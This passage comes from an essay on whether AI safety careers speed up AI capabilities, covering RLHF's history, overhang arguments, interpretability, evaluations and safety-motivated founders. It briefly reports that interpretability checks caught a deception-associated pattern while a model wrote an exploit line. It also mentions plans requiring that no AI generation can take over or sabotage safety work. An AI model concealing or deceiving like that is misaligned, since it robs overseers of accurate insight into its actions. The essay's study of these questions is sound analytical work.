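3. There is a 49% chance that they leave and save 100 in global health, which contributes 49.

The total is 1,374 lives, almost seven times the total for a full career in global health. The odds are no better than before. Nearly all of the gain comes from being able to leave a harmful career halfway through.

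Real feedback is never this good. Suppose instead that the feedback is right 60% of the time, whether the job is helpful or harmful, and that the person leaves if told the job is harmful. The total falls to 375 lives, which is still better than global health. Even feedback that is right only 54% of the time would be enough to beat global health, provided that the person acts on it.

| What happens at the halfway point | Expected lives saved |
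|---|---|
| Stays in AI without learning anything | 100 |
| Works in global health throughout | 200 |
| Learns the sign for certain and leaves if it is negative | 1,374 |
| Gets a verdict that is right 60% of the time and acts on it | 375 |
| Gets the same verdict but ignores bad news half the time | 237 |
| Learns for certain and leaves, but the harm continues anyway | 149 |

The last two rows show how the option can lose its value. *Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety* argues that specialised skills, professional networks and a reputation in the field make it hard to leave, and that committed people are more likely to explain away contrary evidence. In the example, someone who ignores bad verdicts more than about 64% of the time would do better to start in global health. Leaving also may not end the harm, because a researcher who resigns can't withdraw a technique that other people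 are already using. If the harm in the second half happens regardless, the AI career is worth less than the alternative even with perfect knowledge.

Useful feedback may be hard to get, too. Karnofsky said in the 80,000 Hours interview that AI safety now offers many projects with clear goals, where people can tell whether they have succeeded. But he also gave examples of projects that succeed and still do harm, such as an alignment method that works well enough to give people a false sense of security. A researcher on that project would get good results and praise from colleagues without learning whether the work did more good than harm. Researchers may also not have time to use what they have learned if the most important decisions about AI come within the next few years, as many people in the field expect.

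People can do some of the learning before they take a job. In his exchange with Hazem, Dickens advised people not to start a career in AI safety unless they could explain why safety work has done harm in the past and how they would avoid repeating it. He thought this mattered more than adjusting the numbers in a model.

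## Safety research that speeds up AI capabilities

Dickens criticized past safety research for making AI easier to sell. A model that ignores instructions, invents facts or insults its users is a poor product, so a method that makes models do what people want also makes them more valuable. More useful models attract customers and investors, and rival companies spend more to catch up. Much of that money pays for more capable models, which may arrive before anyone knows how to control them.

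People who do this kind of safety research often accept that it speeds up AI capabilities. Sam Marks, who leads an Anthropic team that works on supervising AI systems, wrote in 2026 that progress on alignment will more or less inevitably speed up commercialisation, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults. He was responding to Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher, who argues in *What just happened?* (2026) that alignment researchers did a great deal to advance AI over the past decade. They disagree about whether the safety gains justified speeding up AI, and much of their disagreement is about a single technique.

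### How RLHF works

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had learned to predict the next word in text from the internet. Someone who asked it a question might get an answer, or might get a list of similar questions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, turned it into a model called InstructGPT that did what users asked. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. It has three steps:

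1. Contractors wrote good answers to a range of prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This is called supervised fine-tuning.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each prompt. The researchers used about 33,000 prompts and their rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score.
3. The first model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the first model to earn higher scores. A penalty stopped it from drifting too far from the version produced in step 1.

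The scores have a precise meaning. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The reward model gives an answer a 50% chance of being preferred to another with the same score, and a 73% chance if it scores one point higher. Once the model can predict people's choices, researchers can use it to grade far more answers than people could read.

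Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion and had not gone through any of the three steps. They still preferred the smaller model's answers when the researchers put examples of good answers in GPT-3's prompt.

Ngo cites this result as evidence that RLHF mattered, but mistakenly describes the larger model as one that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning. Ouyang and colleagues did train a supervised model with 175 billion parameters, but they used it as the baseline for measuring how often people preferred each of the other models. The mistake matters because the dispute is largely about how much RLHF adds to imitation alone. A better comparison is between models of the same size. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the supervised model about 73% of the time,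 and to plain GPT-3 about 85% of the time. Contractors who had supplied none of the training data had similar preferences.

Training the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computing that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones. InstructGPT was also safer in some ways. On tasks that called for answers based only on the supplied text, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But when users asked for toxic text, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 did.

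### The dispute over what RLHF did

Paul Christiano, one of the InstructGPT researchers, worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), he argued that researchers need to build basic solutions before they can make progress on harder problems. He hoped to move on to methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue with each other and a person judges. These methods rely on much of the same machinery as RLHF.

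Christiano thought the harm was small. He argued that imitation works nearly as well as RLHF, so RLHF added little to companies' revenue, and that companies would have adopted it anyway once it became important. He guessed that his own work in those years had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

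Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments on Christiano's post. OpenAI had released ChatGPT two months earlier, and Habryka thought RLHF was almost the only difference between it and GPT-3. Analysts estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users by January 2023, faster than any earlier consumer app. Habryka judged that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and had advanced AI capabilities as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have. He attributed at least half of this effect to RLHF.

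Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily try, and because the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought people would have noticed soon anyway, perhaps when OpenAI released GPT-4. The two turned out to disagree less than it had seemed. Habryka was comparing the $10 billion with total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so it was an increase of only 2% to 5%. Christiano estimated that without the ChatGPT release, artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) would arrive one to four weeks later. Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks. If RLHF deserves half the credit, its share of Habryka's estimate is four to eight weeks.

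There is little evidence to decide between them. Christiano compared two similar OpenAI models, one with supervised training and one with RLHF, and judged the difference to be modest, but the models may also have differed in other ways. Habryka pointed to the early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved so erratically that he considered it unsellable. His argument relied on an outsider's guess that Microsoft had not used RLHF, and another commenter thought the problem was that Microsoft had done the supervised training badly. The 73% figure from the InstructGPT experiment suggests that users would have noticed the difference, but it doesn't measure how many would have stayed away from a chatbot without RLHF. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has since said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

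Ngo quotes that remark in his history, which also undermines the claim that someone else would have done the work. ChatGPT drew on InstructGPT's techniques and much of the code from WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI project that let models browse the web. Several researchers had joined WebGPT for safety reasons, because they thought a model that could look things up would be more honest. One member of the team described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". At DeepMind, another researcher with a background in safety led work on Sparrow, a similar chatbot trained with RLHF, and Anthropic was building one too. So the person who would otherwise have done the work was often another safety researcher, who could have made the same excuse.

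A commenter put a related dilemma to Christiano. If companies would have developed RLHF anyway, his work made no difference, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm. Christiano answered that doing things sooner matters, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. This is a good answer, but timing matters for the harms as well as the benefits. If safety researchers brought RLHF forward by a year, they gained a year to study its weaknesses, but they also gave companies an extra year to sell it. A defender can't credit the research with the extra year of study and dismiss the extra year of sales as inevitable.

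The benefits also took longer than Christiano had hoped. He conceded in the same discussion that the more advanced methods needed models about 100 times larger than he had expected, so researchers could have worked on something else while companies developed RLHF. Ngo thinks those methods essentially never came. Marks is more positive, and argues that today's models could cause a lot of havoc but mostly don't, partly because of this kind of work.

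Safety researchers' work on RLHF probably made powerful AI arrive between a few days and two months sooner. That speedup is too small to show that the work was a disaster, but large enough that the work needed substantial benefits to outweigh it.

### The overhang argument

Christiano also argued that slowing AI down by avoiding RLHF would have achieved less than it seemed, because of an overhang. An overhang is a stock of unused computing power or ideas that could make later AI progress sudden. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

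1. Some of the inputs to AI, such as computer chips, keep improving whether or not AI developers make full use of them.
2. If developers hold back, unused inputs accumulate.
3. When developers later realise what those inputs can do, they use them up quickly, and AI becomes much more capable in a short time.
4. Fast progress near the dangerous level is worse than fast progress now, because researchers learn most from systems that are almost dangerous, and governments need time to respond.
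5. So using up the easy gains now makes later progress slower and safer.

For example, suppose AI becomes dangerous once spending on the largest models has grown a thousandfold, in three tenfold steps. The figures below are invented.

| What developers do | When AI becomes dangerous | Time spent on the last step |
|---|---|---|
| Start now, with each step taking three years | Year 9 | 3 years |
| Wait until year 7, then catch up, with each step taking one year | Year 10 | 1 year |
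| Start now and attract investors, so that the second and third steps take one year each | Year 5 | 1 year |

The overhang argument is based on the first two rows. Starting now loses one year overall but gives researchers two more years with systems that are almost dangerous, which could well be a good trade. In the third row, the early start attracts so much money that the world loses five years and gets nothing in return.

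Ngo mainly objects that people can use the argument to justify speeding up anything. Safety researchers have used it to defend better algorithms, more investment and greater public awareness of AI, each time assuming that some other input would run short later. If they speed up every input, none will be left to slow progress. Ngo recalls that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued that faster progress on algorithms would reduce the overhang of computing power. Ngo later learned that Altman was planning to raise enormous sums to build chip factories, which would have increased the supply of computing power. Ngo adds that AI investment accounted for 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, so the supply of hardware clearly responds to progress in AI. He also notes that many safety researchers now take seriously the possibility that AI systems will rapidly improve their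 own software without needing more chips, in which case, he argues, a build-up of hardware was never the main danger.

The best reply, from a commenter on Ngo's post, is that the argument is about the speed of progress at a given level of capability, not in a given year. If AI reaches the almost-dangerous level sooner, the world has fewer chips at that point, so the next stage takes longer. This is true even if better software drives the final acceleration, because AI systems that improve software also need chips to run on.

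The reply addresses Ngo's point about software, but it still depends on the first premise, that the supply of chips grows at much the same rate whatever AI developers do. The commenter conceded that impressive demonstrations can attract more investment in hardware. ChatGPT did attract such investment, so the overhang argument is a poor defence of RLHF. Another commenter thought the timing had turned out about as badly as possible, because rapid self-improvement now looks likely to coincide with the fastest growth in hardware spending. Even Christiano claimed only that overhangs cancel most of the benefit of going slower, so speeding up would still do some harm.

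### How far one person or company can move the date

The harm from a speed-up depends on its size. 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* collected the views of 11 experts on whether people who worry about AI should take jobs that advance capabilities. One expert pointed out that around 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher would increase the total by one part in 6,000. The expert thought the benefits for safety were likely to be much larger.

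If every author contributes equally, and progress is proportional to the number of authors, one extra author brings AI forward by about an hour and a half for each year of work. But contributions are very unequal. Another adviser in the same collection said top researchers and engineers are individually responsible for large amounts of progress. Someone who contributes 100 times as much as the average author would bring AI forward by about six days a year. The comparison also leaves out influence on investors and rivals, which was the main way RLHF sped up AI progress. However, the field has grown since 2021, so an average newcomer's share is now smaller. The adviser said the argument did not apply to large companies or funders.

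Losing even an hour and a half of preparation may matter when so much is at stake. Suppose that an extra year of preparation would reduce the chance that AI kills everyone by one percentage point. Losing an hour and a half would then raise that chance by 1.7 in a million, which is equivalent to about 13,000 deaths, far more than the 70 or so lives that the benchmark donor saves.

The adviser's argument works better if it compares the share that one person adds to each field. By 80,000 Hours' count of the field, one more person adds about one part in 1,000 to research on alignment and control, six times the share that an average author adds to capabilities. If a year of safety research is worth about as much as a year of delay, a safety researcher can speed up capabilities somewhat and still do more good than harm. Someone who works only on capabilities has no safety research to offset the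 harm, so the job needs some other benefit to justify it.

The most recent estimate for a whole company concerns Anthropic. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the first and largest stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He called this very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That is about 5% to 7% of six weeks, presumably because other companies carry on in the meantime.

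This estimate leaves out some ways the delay might help. Anthropic can use the six weeks to make its model safer, which may matter more than the date. The median also doesn't show less likely outcomes, such as other companies following Anthropic's example and postponing dangerous capabilities by months. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) noted that, separately from the training delay, Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. But all of this is far less than the slowdown the forecasters want. Lifland (2026) says on the group's behalf in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years, and probably an international agreement.

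If a six-week delay at a leading company slows overall AI progress by only a few days, a six-week speedup at one company should also have little effect, as long as its rivals don't react. ChatGPT mattered because rivals reacted to it. Safety researchers should therefore worry more about publishing a method that every company will copy, or making a product that persuades investors to spend far more, than about helping an employer finish a model slightly sooner.

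### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside AI models. Anthropic used interpretability methods in its safety assessments of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. A commenter on Ngo's post cites a case from the Mythos assessment in which a pattern of activity associated with concealment or deception appeared while the model wrote the line that activated an exploit. Checks like this could reveal problems that the model's answers do not.

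The same understanding can help people build better models. In 2021 Anthropic researchers described "induction heads", small mechanisms that help language models continue a pattern that appeared earlier in a text. The following year, Stanford researchers designing a faster alternative to the standard architecture used a test based on induction heads to find out what their designs lacked. They might have found the weakness without it, so it is hard to measure how much the safety research sped up their work.

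Good interpretability could also lead companies to release models they would otherwise have held back. One of the advisers in 80,000 Hours' collection warned that even a pure gain in safety can be dangerous if it has this effect or hides signs of later problems. Whether that happens depends on how reliable the checks are. The evidence that interpretability has sped up AI is much weaker than the evidence about RLHF. That could change, because Marks and others want to judge interpretability research by whether it works in practical applications. This is a sensible way to tell real insights from illusory ones, but it favours findings that companies can also use to improve their products.

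### Evaluations as training targets

Researchers design capability evaluations to find out what AI models can do, often so that companies and governments will know when a model is becoming dangerous. Developers can also use a good test to make their models more capable, by training them on similar tasks or by trying several training methods and keeping the one that gives the best score.

In January 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, acknowledged that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, Epoch's test of very difficult mathematics, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them. Even if OpenAI kept that agreement, it could have used the scores to decide which methods to pursue.

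Safety benchmarks can have the same problem. A researcher who worked on *Safetywashing*, a study of such benchmarks, commented on Ngo's post that about half of those studied were highly correlated with general capabilities. Developers can often raise their scores on these correlated benchmarks just by making their models more capable, so publishing one may encourage capabilities work that they can describe as safety work.

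Safety research is especially hard to separate from capabilities research in Marks's own field, scalable oversight, which looks for ways to judge AI work that people can't easily check. Developers can already train models on mathematics and programming by marking answers right or wrong, but they can't mark a research plan or a philosophical argument that way. A reliable way to grade such work would help people supervise advanced AI, but it would also let developers train models to do more of it. Ngo expects the difficulty of grading this work to be one of the next big bottlenecks in capabilities. He also predicts that most of the resulting methods will be good enough to train current models but not to supervise much more capable ones, in which case companies would get most of the benefit.

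### Automated alignment research

Automating alignment research might let safety keep pace with capabilities. Ngo says Anthropic has pushed hard for this over the past year, but he objects that making models better at alignment research is extremely similar to making them better at capabilities research. He says it is easy to imagine that if companies had automated alignment research a few years ago, the AI systems would have invented reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering and greatly advanced capabilities.

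Marks defends a version of the plan in which each generation of AI helps make the next one safe. It requires that no generation be able to take over or sabotage the work, and that each be capable enough to help make its successor safe. Marks argues that if the plan has any chance of working, even small improvements in the safety and usefulness of current models are valuable. Ngo replies that nobody can measure how close a model is to taking over, so a company could keep believing the plan was working until it failed.

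They disagree partly about who will solve the alignment problem. If AI systems will eventually do most of the work, as another commenter suggested, capabilities research does less harm, because it also produces better alignment researchers. But this reasoning, like the overhang argument, can justify almost any improvement in AI. It is more convincing when a company reserves its models for safety work. Anthropic is trying a small version of this, and will wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. That could give its safety researchers a two-week head start, but it doesn't stop other companies from using their own models to improve capabilities immediately.

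## Safety-motivated recruits who went on to build frontier AI

Safety researchers can speed up AI by inventing methods that companies adopt, or by changing what they work on. People who entered the field to reduce the risks have made AI more capable in three main ways. Some founded frontier companies because they wanted careful people to build AI first. Some moved from safety jobs to capabilities jobs. Others kept a safety title while their work increasingly resembled capabilities research. Someone who chooses an AI risk career today may not intend to do any of this, but they could change their mind later.

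### Companies founded to make AI safer

Shane Legg was active on LessWrong and gave talks about the dangers of AGI before he co-founded DeepMind in 2010. Ngo, who joined the company in 2018, recalls in *What just happened?* that Legg had recently started two teams there. One worked on technical safety. The other, which some staff nicknamed the "danger team", worked towards AGI by training AI systems to control characters in simulated worlds.

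OpenAI began in 2015, partly as a response to DeepMind, which Google had bought the year before. Early that year Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. In a May email to Elon Musk that later came out in court, he said that stopping people from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

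Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Amodei told Fortune in 2023 that the group had believed more strongly than most people at OpenAI that models would keep getting better with more computing power, and that they would also need work on alignment or safety. Anthropic describes its strategy as a bet that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused companies at the frontier.

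Fear of AI was only one of the motives. Demis Hassabis and other senior people at DeepMind were scientists with strong views about how to build intelligence, and all three companies needed investors who expected a return. But each new company gave the next founders a rival to worry about. Ngo argues that Amodei, by racing for OpenAI, helped create the problem he now hopes to solve by racing for Anthropic.

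### Scaling up GPT-2 and GPT-3

Amodei ran OpenAI's safety team before he led the work that made its language models much larger, and he gave safety reasons for enlarging them. His team wanted to train models on human feedback, but OpenAI's first language model, GPT-1, was too weak to learn much from it. Ngo quotes Amodei telling the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a model "strong enough that we can really have a meaningful conversation about human values".

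GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many. Amodei proposed to train GPT-3 on 10,000 of the most powerful chips available, at a time when researchers considered a few dozen a lot. According to Hao's book *Empire of AI*, Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible but not release the results immediately, so that it would have a lead over less careful developers and time to make the models safe. Some of his colleagues wanted to scale more gradually. Safety researchers also disagreed with each other. As Ngo understands it, Paul Christiano opposed the scaling and Geoffrey Irving, another member of the safety team, supported it.

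The plan depended on OpenAI keeping its lead. When OpenAI began offering access to GPT-3 in June 2020, researchers at Google, DeepMind, Meta and several Chinese companies asked their employers for the resources to build something similar. OpenAI had shown its rivals what to copy, although most of them did not commit fully until after ChatGPT was released.

Outsiders can easily misjudge Amodei's motives. Four of Anthropic's future founders, including Amodei, co-wrote a January 2020 paper on scaling laws, which are formulas that predict how much a model will improve with more data, computing power and parameters. Ngo originally cited the paper as proof that Amodei would publish even research that plainly sped up AI. He withdrew the claim after one commenter pointed out that OpenAI had held the paper back for about six months and another reported hearing that Amodei had opposed publishing it.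 Ngo also credits Anthropic with not releasing its chatbot, Claude, before ChatGPT came out. A company that cared only about winning would probably have released it.

### Safety teams whose work changed

Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in 2019. Hardly anyone there was working on language at the time, because DeepMind's leaders doubted that a system could become intelligent by reading text without experience of the world. Irving argued that language already contains what people have learned from the world. He also knew how large OpenAI's unreleased models were, though he could not state their size explicitly. The writer Sebastian Mallaby, whom Ngo quotes, says Irving's arrival "tipped the balance". In 2020 Irving and his colleague Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Irving then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind trained with RLHF.

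Irving presented Sparrow as alignment research, and it made a model better at following rules. But the work also helped DeepMind develop Gemini, now its main commercial model. DeepMind would probably have turned to language models without him once GPT-3 appeared, so he may have sped up that shift by some months.

He later left for the UK government's AI Security Institute. He explained that safety work inside companies both improves safety and speeds up AI, and that he had hoped the safety benefits would be larger. He still thinks the arguments for doing this work are often correct, but wrote, "I found them uneasy to live in day to day". His account is unusually good evidence of how such a career feels, because he had little to gain from admitting his unease.

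Anthropic's first paper had a similar change of purpose. Its stated aim was to train an assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless, and to "tackle alignment directly". But no suitable assistant existed, so the researchers first had to build one, which became a forerunner of Claude. Ngo calls that description ironic to the point of absurdity. This seems too harsh, since people can't study how to align an assistant that nobody has built. But he is right that so broad a definition of alignment research would include almost any improvement in a model's usefulness.

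### Mechanize

In 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who had all worked at Epoch AI, founded Mechanize. "Our goal is to fully automate work," Besiroglu says in The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*. The company builds simulated workplaces in which AI models attempt tasks such as debugging an application or adding a feature to it, and software grades each attempt. Mechanize sells these environments to the leading AI companies, which use the grades to train their models. It doesn't train models itself, and for now it is concentrating on software engineering.

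Distill Intelligence's *Latest Mechanize News & Updates* lists 30 to 50 employees for Mechanize and an April 2026 funding round that raised $9.1 million at a $500 million valuation.

Mechanize's founders don't claim to be making AI safer. When they launched the company, they said that automating all labour could bring explosive economic growth and much higher living standards. They have since argued that full automation is inevitable, and that people can only choose whether to hasten it or wait for others to do it. Before the company was founded, Barnett had publicly argued that AI was less dangerous than many people in the field believed.

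Mechanize is therefore a debatable example of safety-motivated people changing course. Epoch's staff never had to agree about the risks, but funders who worried about those risks paid for much of Epoch's work. From the funders' point of view, they helped Mechanize's three founders gain expertise and a reputation that the founders then used to speed up AI, and the founders' honesty about their aims does not lessen that effect.

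Another business like Mechanize is Situational Awareness, an investment fund run by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety research at OpenAI. Its research director, Carl Shulman, used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the first organisations to study AI risk. According to Ngo, the fund recently invested $400 million to relieve a bottleneck in chip production. A commenter objected that Aschenbrenner had openly called for the United States to extend its lead in AI, so he was doing what he said he would. Ngo replied that Aschenbrenner's reasons for racing were largely about safety.

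### How many people move to capabilities work

These well-known cases may not be typical. The largest attempt to count ordinary careers is *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, in which Christopher Clay examined 647 profiles of people from nine fellowships in AI safety and governance. About 80% were still working in AI safety, mostly for non-profits. When a commenter asked how many had gone to frontier companies, Clay estimated 4.5%, or around 30 people, excluding those explicitly on safety teams.

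Clay warns that the results are only a rough guide. The profiles came from LinkedIn, so the count misses anyone who did not mention their fellowship there, and people who have left the field may be less likely to mention it. Some of the 647 were still in a fellowship and had not yet had a chance to leave. Clay used AI tools and personal judgement to decide who worked in AI safety, without a formal definition.

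The 4.5% also does not measure how many people do capabilities work. It could include lawyers, policy staff and security engineers at frontier companies. But it excludes safety staff whose research mainly improves products, as well as people at companies such as Mechanize that supply the frontier companies.

MATS, a research training programme that supplied a third of Clay's profiles, surveyed its alumni in 2024. Seventy-two people responded, or 46% of those who had taken part in its first four rounds. Of the respondents, 78% were doing alignment research, either in a job or independently, and 1.4% were working on capabilities.

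The 1.4% figure represents one of the 72 respondents. Even if they were a random sample, this result would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 7.5%. They were not a random sample, because about 85 alumni did not reply. If 10% of the non-respondents were working on capabilities, the rate for all alumni would be about 6%.

In the same report, MATS lists three alumni who said they worked on capabilities. Two of them replied too late to be included in the statistics, which suggests that missing responses affected the survey's results. One of the three was on Anthropic's pretraining team, which handles the first and largest stage of training a model, and another described the work as "alignment and pretraining at Anthropic". The third was at a programme for start-ups intended to improve AI safety, which many people would not call capabilities work. MATS had originally listed five people,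 but removed two who had not completed the MATS programme in the period it was studying.

Both counts suggest that most people who train for AI safety stay in it for at least a few years, but they don't show what those people would have done without the training. Neel Nanda, who now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, nearly took a job at the trading firm Jane Street before he spent a year on AI safety internships. If someone like him later moved to capabilities work, AI companies would gain a researcher they might otherwise never have had. A recruit who had always planned to work for an AI company would make much less difference by doing so.

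### Why a few founders can outweigh many careers

An accurate count of ordinary careers can still miss most of the harm. Suppose again that a year of work by the field's 1,000 or so alignment and control researchers is worth as much as a year's delay. A founder who brings dangerous AI forward by one year would then cancel out 1,000 years of individual work, or 25 careers of 40 years each. If the most important decisions about AI come within five years, only five years of each career matter, and the founder would cancel out 200 careers.

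One commenter on *What just happened?* guessed that the whole AI safety community had brought AI forward by two to four years at most. On the same assumptions, a four-year speedup is equivalent to 800 of the five-year careers, or most of the current field.

Surveys are also likely to miss such people. If one recruit in 1,000 founds a company that has effects on this scale, a sample of 647 has a 52% chance of including none of them. MATS took its first participants in the winter of 2021–22, when DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic already existed, so its alumni provide no evidence about how those companies began.

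Exceptional careers can also do a great deal of good. One respondent to the MATS survey said that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, would not exist without the programme. Recruiters would be mistaken to consider only the harmful founders or only the helpful ones. The possibility of either makes the total effect of recruiting much less certain than one would infer from an 80% retention rate.

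### Why people change course

Money is the most obvious reason to take a capabilities job. An alignment researcher who commented on *What just happened?* could probably earn ten times as much in one. Employees of frontier companies may also own shares that gain value as the company's models improve. Capabilities jobs also offer status, talented colleagues and interesting work. Another commenter remembers Amodei staying up late to code when he first got excited about machine learning, and thinking he could be really good at it.

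Ngo uses himself as an example. He says he joined OpenAI in 2021 in large part because he was attracted to money, prestige and power. When he reread one of the few early posts about whether to criticise AI companies, he found he had strongly downvoted it because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. He also recalls avoiding the thought that Altman might not mean what he said about safety. He describes his former self as sycophantic, and thinks people who want approval tend to accept whichever argument lets them keep it.

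Jan Kulveit, who leads an alignment research group in Prague, agreed with much of this but thought Ngo was asking too much of people. In early 2023 his group discussed several ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to work through a problem in writing, but decided not to publish the ideas. Kulveit wrote in reply to Ngo that nobody gives researchers credit for work they choose not to do, and that the group had trouble keeping staff and raising money. He believes that pursuing the ideas might have helped the group grow and made its members richer and better known. The group's funding has improved since the start of 2026, but he thinks the point still holds.

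Kulveit thinks drift happens when people's beliefs gradually shift until the well-paid option seems harmless or even helpful. People rarely decide to do something they believe is terrible in return for money. He does not think cleverness protects anyone from this, because "the justification engine just produces smarter justifications". The researcher who could earn ten times as much disagreed that the sacrifice was so hard, arguing that nobody should want a few million dollars in exchange for a greater chance of dying. Kulveit accepted that some people can hold on to that thought, but he knows only tens of them.

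If Kulveit is right, a recruit's sincerity today is weak evidence of what they will believe after five years at a frontier company. He would rather change the incentives than rely on self-sacrifice. Ngo replied that he was not trying to reform everyone, and that a small group with high standards could have a large influence, as the early AI safety movement did.

### Persuasion and rationalisation

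People sometimes change their minds about AI because they have learned something. But someone persuaded by a good argument and someone who wants a higher salary may give the same reasons for joining a company, and the second person may not realise that the salary is their motive. Rationalisation doesn't make an argument false, so the case for building AI carefully before someone else builds it carelessly has to be judged on its merits, whoever benefits from it.

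People's motives matter most when nobody can check their conclusions, and some behaviour gives clues to those motives. Ngo suggests people say in advance which beliefs their decision depends on, and publicly admit it if those beliefs prove wrong. He thinks that if Amodei had publicly discussed his intention that Anthropic would not advance capabilities, employees and outsiders could have responded better when the company began advancing them. It is a bad sign if someone keeps the same conclusion while their reasons for it keep changing. Ngo recalls people at DeepMind arguing that language models were a safer route to AGI than reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for success. Safety researchers at all three leading companies went on to apply reinforcement learning to language models. Ngo considers this significant evidence that the original argument was insincere.

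The evidence is weaker than Ngo suggests, because someone can sincerely think that a language model with some reinforcement learning is safer than a system trained by reinforcement learning alone. Other commenters thought most of the disagreement was honest. Nobody knows how to solve alignment, so intelligent people will make different bets. One commenter pointed out that Christiano and the researcher Jacob Hilton left OpenAI to work at a small organisation that studies alignment theory, which is hard to explain if they mainly wanted prestige. Ngo answered that a few years at a famous company may provide most of the benefit. That may be true, but if his theory fits both staying and leaving, neither is evidence for it.

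A commenter showed that Yudkowsky, one of the harshest critics of the AI companies, had praised one of OpenAI's papers on human feedback at the time. The researchers had foreseen that their method would fail if pushed too far, and had measured how far that was. Ngo said this moved him slightly towards thinking the work had been a reasonable bet that looks bad only in hindsight.

### Whether the movement has done more good than harm

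Asya Bergal funds recruitment and training for AI safety at Coefficient Giving, where her team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. She defends this work in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), mainly by arguing that a person who persuades one equally talented friend to work in the field for life almost doubles their own impact.

Bergal has some evidence that recruitment influenced successful careers. In 2023 her team asked 329 people what had most influenced their careers. Without prompting, 60% named a programme or organisation that the team funded among their top four influences. University groups came first, at 25%, followed by 80,000 Hours at 20%. The survey covered only people who already did work that the team considered valuable, or who seemed likely to, so it can't show how many other recruits went on to do harm. Bergal also warns that respondents may have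 had programmes her team funded in mind because they knew who was asking.

Recruiters who take credit for the good careers they influence should also accept some responsibility for the bad ones. Bergal accepts this principle but thinks it favours the movement. She argues that anyone who blames the movement for the founding of frontier AI companies must also credit it with the wider effort to prevent catastrophe. Without the movement, she thinks, people would face the same dangers with less understanding and less time to prepare. Habryka similarly argues that if the companies count against the movement, its long public record of warning about AI and its role as a place people turn to for ideas about what to do must count in its favour. He thinks these benefits may outweigh the harm from speeding up AI, though he also finds it "pretty plausible" that the total effect has been strongly negative.

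Their point about fair accounting is right, but it compares the movement as it was with no movement at all, a comparison few people choosing a career need to make. A better comparison is with a movement that warned about AI and did safety research but refused to build frontier models. One commenter on *What just happened?* argued that such a movement would have produced many more groups like Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy. Alignment research would then be further ahead at today's level of capabilities. Another replied that safety-minded people had also gained influence over how companies build AI, and that this should count as a benefit. The first commenter agreed, but found it suspicious that the movement's aims had shifted from advancing alignment towards putting its own members in charge.

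Bergal's defence is more convincing about the future. So many people and so much money now go into AI for other reasons that one more recruit who ends up in capabilities work will make less difference than Legg or Amodei did. Habryka expects recruitment programmes to do harm if they mainly lead people to places where they will be rewarded for building more powerful AI or becoming more powerful themselves, and to do good if they lead to jobs where people are rewarded for helping others understand the situation accurately.

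### If less careful people had led instead

Defenders of the safety-minded founders argue that someone was going to build frontier AI, and that it is better if its leaders take the risks seriously. A commenter on *What just happened?* considered what would have happened if everyone worried about extinction had refused to do anything that advanced AI. The commenter thought that Google, Facebook and Nvidia would still have made progress, though more slowly, and that politicians would have treated people who warned that AI could kill everyone as outsiders, because no chief executive would have been saying the same.

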